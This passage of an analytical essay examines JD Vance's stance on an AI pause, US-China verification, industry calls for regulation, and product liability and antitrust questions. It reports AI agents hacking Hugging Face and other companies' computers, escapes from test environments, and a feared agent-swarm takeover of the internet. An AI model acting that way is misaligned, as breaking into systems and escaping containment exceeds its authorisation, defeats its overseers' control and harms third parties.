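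Vance addressed only the top row of the table. He asked what would happen if the United States paused and China did not, which is the worst result for America. He did not discuss a pause by both countries, but Douthat had asked only about the American government. Vance gave a reason for the United States not to pause without knowing what China will do, but no reason to think that a joint pause would be bad.

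The table also assumes that winning the race is worth a lot. *AI 2027* gives a reason to doubt this, because in its worse ending the winner loses control of its own AI. Suppose that this danger cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 2:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the United States does best to pause if China pauses and to race if China races. If *p* is the probability that China really stops, pausing gives an average score of 3*p*, and racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is better when *p* is above one half. For example, racing scores 1.3 and pausing 0.9 when *p* is 30%, while pausing scores 2.4 and racing 1.8 when *p* is 80%. Two governments with the same fears could therefore end up in a race or a pause depending on how far they trusted each other, and inspections could raise that trust enough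 for a pause.

Inspections can help even when winning the race is as valuable as in the first table, if they catch cheating early enough for the other country to start racing again. The cheating country would then score 1 instead of 4. With a 50% chance of being caught, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, less than the 3 from keeping the agreement. With these numbers, any chance above one third is enough to make cheating the worse choice. This calculation no longer holds if inspectors find out only after the cheating country has built a decisive lead.

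Kokotajlo's group proposed an agreement of this kind in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and this time the group says it is describing what it thinks should happen. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the group's call for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries. In its scenario, the group estimates a less than 10% chance that a secret project would both stay hidden and move fast enough to win.

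A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that China might sign and cheat anyway, since slowing America could be a goal in itself. The objection is serious because the tables assume that each country cares about how well it does, not only about beating the other. If Beijing cared only about the size of the gap, any joint pause that helped one country would hurt the other. The main reason to think the two governments share an interest is the danger of losing control, since neither would gain from an AI that obeyed nobody. *AI 2027*'s successor has not persuaded everyone that they would act on that interest. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from the newsletter Faster, Please, treated a deal delaying superintelligence until 2040 as an absurd premise.

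Verification is also hard in practice. Inspectors could count chips and measure a large data centre's electricity use, but they would find it much harder to tell whether researchers had discovered a better training method on a few machines. After a long enough pause, a country with better methods could restart with a large advantage.

Vance has defended a verified agreement with a distrusted government on an issue other than AI. In June 2026 he returned to Douthat's Times podcast for an interview titled *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*. They did not discuss AI, but they did discuss the peace deal with Iran. Vance said of Iran's promise to destroy its enriched uranium that people break contracts, and that much of the work lay in "verifying, ensuring, they honor their end of the commitment". Iran would get economic benefits only if it changed its behaviour.

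Iran is an imperfect comparison for China. By Vance's account, Iran was at its weakest when the United States was dealing with it, and uranium is a physical material that inspectors can look for. China is far stronger, and the United States would have to accept inspections of its own companies in return. Still, Vance's approach to Iran shows that he doesn't consider a rival's dishonesty enough reason to refuse a deal. He has not said publicly why the same approach could not work for AI.

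### What the answer revealed about the White House

People who hoped for a pause disagreed about whether Vance's answer was good news. The optimists noted that American officials had for years treated almost every new technology as a competition the country must win against China, whereas Vance had read a long scenario about AI escaping human control and did not dismiss the idea of stopping when asked about it. His question about China was also reasonable, and any serious plan for a pause has to address it.

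The pessimists thought the same words showed that the scenario had failed. If it was meant to make a pause seem worth considering, it had not worked on Vance, who came away talking about an arms race. The administration later titled its AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, which fits this view. The interview also doesn't show how much thought Vance had given to a pause, since Douthat brought it up.

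Concern about advanced AI had reached Vance, as the optimists say, but the pessimists are right that rivalry with China remained the basis of policy. Blaming *AI 2027* for the arms race is less fair, because officials were already talking about one before it appeared. Vance's "I don't know" leaves open what he would do if he thought China would stop too.

### Talks with China in 2026

Some evidence on that point has since emerged. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. An incident channel would be useful even without a pause. If an AI system attacked Chinese computers because its American developer had lost control of it, the two governments could talk before Beijing concluded that Washington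 had ordered the attack.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026).

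Vance had taken the same position on weapons earlier in the year, when he told Air Force Academy graduates that humans, not machines, must make "decisions over life and death", Axios reported. Such a rule is easier to accept than a pause because both countries can follow it and still develop AI as fast as they like. But it is hard to check from outside, since a drone may look the same whether or not a person approved its target.

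The talks make it harder to argue that China refuses to discuss limits, but they do not yet show that either China or the United States would stop developing more capable AI. Neither government has announced a cap on training or a right to inspect the other's data centres, so an American president considering a pause would still have to rely mostly on intelligence reports to answer the question Vance asked in Rome.

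## September 2026: AI companies ask for limits and Vance objects

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, urged AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about that summer, and he was alarmed that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes Amodei's worry that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

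In June, Amodei had already called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", modelled on the rules for cars, aeroplanes and drugs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's policy framework that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that state laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices were no longer enough.

Amodei's rivals were sympathetic this time. Elon Musk, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google responded favourably to his proposal. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on X that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and that one person or company might use a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everybody else. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Altman's statement and describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned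 that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade".

On 13 September, President Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, and blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". By the next day he was calling the concerns a "hoax" and part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* (2026).

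### "A bit of a Trojan horse"

Vance spoke to reporters that Monday, 14 September, and sounded calmer than the president. He said AI obviously had risks and benefits, the news agency IANS reported. But he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them", which seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". He named no company and did not say what any of them stood to gain.

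When a reporter asked about the weekend's calls for a pause, Vance said that the administration was concerned and wanted to "regulate smartly", and that the United States had to stay ahead of China in a long-term race. He neither endorsed a pause nor explicitly ruled one out, so headlines saying that he rejected a slowdown slightly overstated what he said. Reporters pressed him on whether people should be frightened, and he answered, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything", according to PBS News' *Vance says Americans should not be scared of AI* (2026).

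Vance also said that Congress and the White House should ideally agree on any regulatory system, so that it would last. This is a sensible aim, since a new president can cancel an executive order in a day. But neither was in a hurry. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington". No new law will pass if both have to agree and neither is keen. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, took the opposite view to Vance on China. In PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), he argued that the United States could strengthen safeguards without losing the race.

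### "If you're building Frankenstein, stop"

On the All-In Podcast, a business show his old ally David Sacks helped start, Vance also asked why people at the frontier of AI were announcing that they had built Frankenstein and proposing "a one-world governance structure" as the solution. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said in the interview, which Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) covered on 16 September. If it was too late to stop, he wanted the companies to build defences and hand them out.

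Vance also weakened his own charge against Amodei. He said everyone he knew had told him that Amodei was earnest and that his position was "not about regulatory capture". Calling an offer a Trojan horse implies a hidden motive, and Vance was now passing on assurances that Amodei, who had made the most prominent offer, had none. He may still have suspected other executives. A sincere person can also propose a rule that happens to help his company, so it is more useful to examine whether the proposed limits would do that than whether Amodei was sincere.

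A company that took Vance's advice and stopped alone would lose its place to a competitor. Downes quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one lab would mostly "change who the front-runner is". If every American company stopped, the United States would have paused without China, the outcome Vance had feared when Douthat asked him about a pause in 2025.

Vance also complained that companies "desperate" for protection from Anthropic's newest models could not get access to defensive tools. In April, Anthropic had limited an early Mythos model to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Wider access could have let more companies patch their systems, but it could also have helped attackers find the same flaws. In June, the Trump administration itself cut off all access to two of Anthropic's models.

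### How the administration handled frontier models in 2026

The administration's main policy, set by an executive order of 2 June, let the government review powerful new models for national security risks for up to 30 days before launch if the developer agreed. On 3 August officials announced they had finished the framework for these reviews, but they didn't publish it or say when companies would start using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had read a draft in July and sent edits, according to Politico reporting cited by Gioino (2026) in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. A White House official said many more companies were involved.

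On 12 June the Commerce Department also issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline worldwide. The government separately asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 system to vetted partners. Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, called this approach "unfocused" and "ad hoc". They asked what standard made a model a security risk, which agency made that decision, what law allowed it and how a company could appeal.

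Vance's worry about incumbents applies to both policies. Three of the largest developers edited an unpublished testing framework, and probably few start-ups had that chance. Sudden orders are also hard on small firms, because a start-up that has built its product on one model has few alternatives when that model becomes unavailable. Gillibrand warned that the uncertainty would lead customers to switch to Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought price mattered more but agreed that the government's unpredictability made the problem worse.

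### Skynet, hackers and Covid

Technology executives met at the White House at the end of September, and Vance spoke afterwards about "doomerism". He said many Americans heard about AI and thought of Skynet, with machines seizing the nuclear weapons and robots killing people. "That's actually not gonna happen," he said, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). But he said people could build AI tools carelessly and those tools could hurt somebody.

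He gave no argument for the first claim, and it leaves out most of what worried Amodei and Altman. An AI system can act against its developer's wishes without robots, as the agents that hacked Hugging Face did with only an internet connection. Vance seems to think of AI as a tool whose danger lies in its users. In Paris in 2025 he had compared it to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which is useful or dangerous depending on who holds it. The comparison fits a criminal using a hacking model better than an agent that picks its own targets.

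Vance took the danger of cyberattacks most seriously. He called them "the most obvious negative use case" of frontier models so far and said the best answer was good cyber defence. For other dangers, he wanted to rely on competition and existing product liability law. "Let's actually try what has worked in the past," he said, adding that they could build from there if it failed. He also said that careful, deliberate rules could make people safer without stopping innovation.

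Competition makes some products safer, because a company whose chatbot keeps deleting its customers' files will lose those customers. It works less well when the victims are strangers, since the buyer of a model that is good at hacking does not suffer when somebody else's bank is robbed. Amodei thinks competition makes the risks worse by encouraging companies to cut corners. Karpf (2026) agrees with him on that point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a hostile review of Amodei's essay.

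A few days later Vance compared the excitement about AI, and the attempts to regulate it, to the authorities' response to the pandemic, according to *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Covid is a fair warning about rules that governments make in a fright and are slow to withdraw. But delay also did harm, because infections were doubling every few days and governments that waited until hospitals were full had only harsh options left. The pandemic is also an awkward precedent for anyone relying on product liability, since the American government shielded vaccine makers from most lawsuits to get vaccines out quickly.

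### How product liability would work

Product liability is the legal duty of a maker to compensate people harmed by a defective product. In the United States it is mostly state law, and the details vary. Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI agent that updates the software on drug pumps. The agent skips a check, a pump delivers too much of a drug, and a patient is badly hurt. The patient's case would go roughly like this:

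1. The patient sues the agent's maker, and probably the hospital and the pump manufacturer as well.
2. Her lawyers show that the agent is a product. Courts have often treated software as a service, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot go ahead.
3. They show that it was defective. In many states this means pointing to a reasonable safer design, such as one in which a nurse has to approve each change. They could also argue that the maker failed to warn the hospital.
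4. They show that the defect caused the injury, and that with the approval step she would have been unharmed.
5. The court puts a figure on her medical bills, lost earnings and suffering, and the maker or its insurer pays.

This approach suits Vance's view of incumbents. A start-up whose product harms nobody doesn't have to file tests or wait for a licence, so it faces little fixed cost that would keep it out of the market. Legislators do not have to predict which dangers will matter. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents that regulators might never have asked for.

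Proving the cause is often the hardest step. A large model can give different answers to the same question, its developer may have changed it since the accident, and the hospital may have given it bad instructions. The danger that Vance put first, a thief using a model to break into a bank, is especially hard to sue over. The developer will say that the thief caused the loss, and courts are often reluctant to blame a maker for somebody else's deliberate crime. Most states also leave purely financial losses to contract law, and a bank's customers have no contract with the developer. Product liability covers only goods that a company puts on the market, so the victims of an agent that escapes during internal testing would have to sue for ordinary negligence. Reuters reported in December 2026 that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed escapes from test environments.

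An obvious objection is that compensation comes after the damage. Defenders of liability reply that companies can see a lawsuit coming and will pay to avoid it, which is often true. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 2% to 1%. A company that expects to pay for the whole accident saves $20 million a year on average, so it buys the safeguard. The incentive is weaker if the company cannot pay the full amount or if victims cannot always prove their case:

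| Situation | Average yearly saving from the safeguard | Worth $10 million? |
|---|---|---|
| The company would pay all $2 billion | $20 million | Yes |
| The company has only $500 million to lose | $5 million | No |
| Victims can prove their case 40% of the time | $8 million | No |

The middle row matters most for the disasters Amodei describes, since very few companies could pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and human extinction would leave no one to compensate. For the same reason, liability restrains rich incumbents more than start-ups with little to lose. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed compulsory insurance and larger damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. Insurance would help, but it would be another cost for newcomers to cover before they could sell anything.

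Liability could also discourage the open releases that Vance favoured in 2024, as open-source developers warned in the dispute over California's SB 1047.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

People on both the right and the left are suspicious of the companies. The Patriot Post's conservative commentary *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from Amodei's rules. On the left, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". A company that is ahead also has less to lose from a slowdown. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

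The specific rules are less convenient for Anthropic. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. According to the headings in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they cover risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies with an employee's access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier more generally. Most of the burden would fall on companies training the most capable models, including Anthropic.

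Vance's suspicion applies most strongly to the speed limit, though a lot depends on how legislators write it. If a leading lab were at 100 on some scale of capability and gaining 20 points a year, a challenger at 80 gaining 30 would catch up in two years. A law that held every developer to 10 points a year would keep the challenger 20 points behind for as long as the law lasted. If that limit applied only above 100, the challenger would close most of the gap in the first year. Rules for the frontier look more like the second version, although they would still stop a newcomer from overtaking quickly. Chinese labs would also limit the benefit to incumbents, because American companies could not rely on their lead for long, or charge what they liked, while customers could download a cheap and improving model from China.

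On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging a version of what Vance suspected. They claimed that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The alleged harm is that subscribers get less for their money if the four companies agree to improve their products more slowly. But the subscribers have to prove an agreement, and executives who praise the same essay in public may each have decided independently to support a slowdown.

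Antitrust law also offers an innocent explanation for the begging that Vance found weird. Competitors who privately agree to slow down risk a lawsuit like this one, but they can generally ask Congress to slow them all down without that risk. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since the 1960s, even when the resulting law would reduce competition. So a company that truly wanted a joint slowdown would have to go to the government, as would a company that wanted to lock in its lead.

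Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The waiver deserves more suspicion than the testing rules because it would let competitors discuss in private how fast to develop AI. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could, for instance, let engineers share a method for stopping runaway agents but not discuss release dates.

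### Scepticism as a campaign position

The Salon analysis *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) calls Vance's stance a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. The stance is convenient for Vance because he can attack the AI companies in front of voters who fear AI, oppose new rules in front of investors who dislike them, and avoid contradicting a president who calls the whole subject a hoax.

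But Vance was warning about incumbents who ask for regulation in July 2024, before Trump had picked him as a running mate and when few voters cared about the subject, so he is unlikely to have invented the argument for the next election. The charge of positioning fits his remarks about Skynet better. In May 2025, after reading *AI 2027*, he told Douthat that he didn't know whether the government could pause. Sixteen months later he told the public that the frightening scenario was not going to happen, although by then AI agents had begun breaking into other companies' computers.
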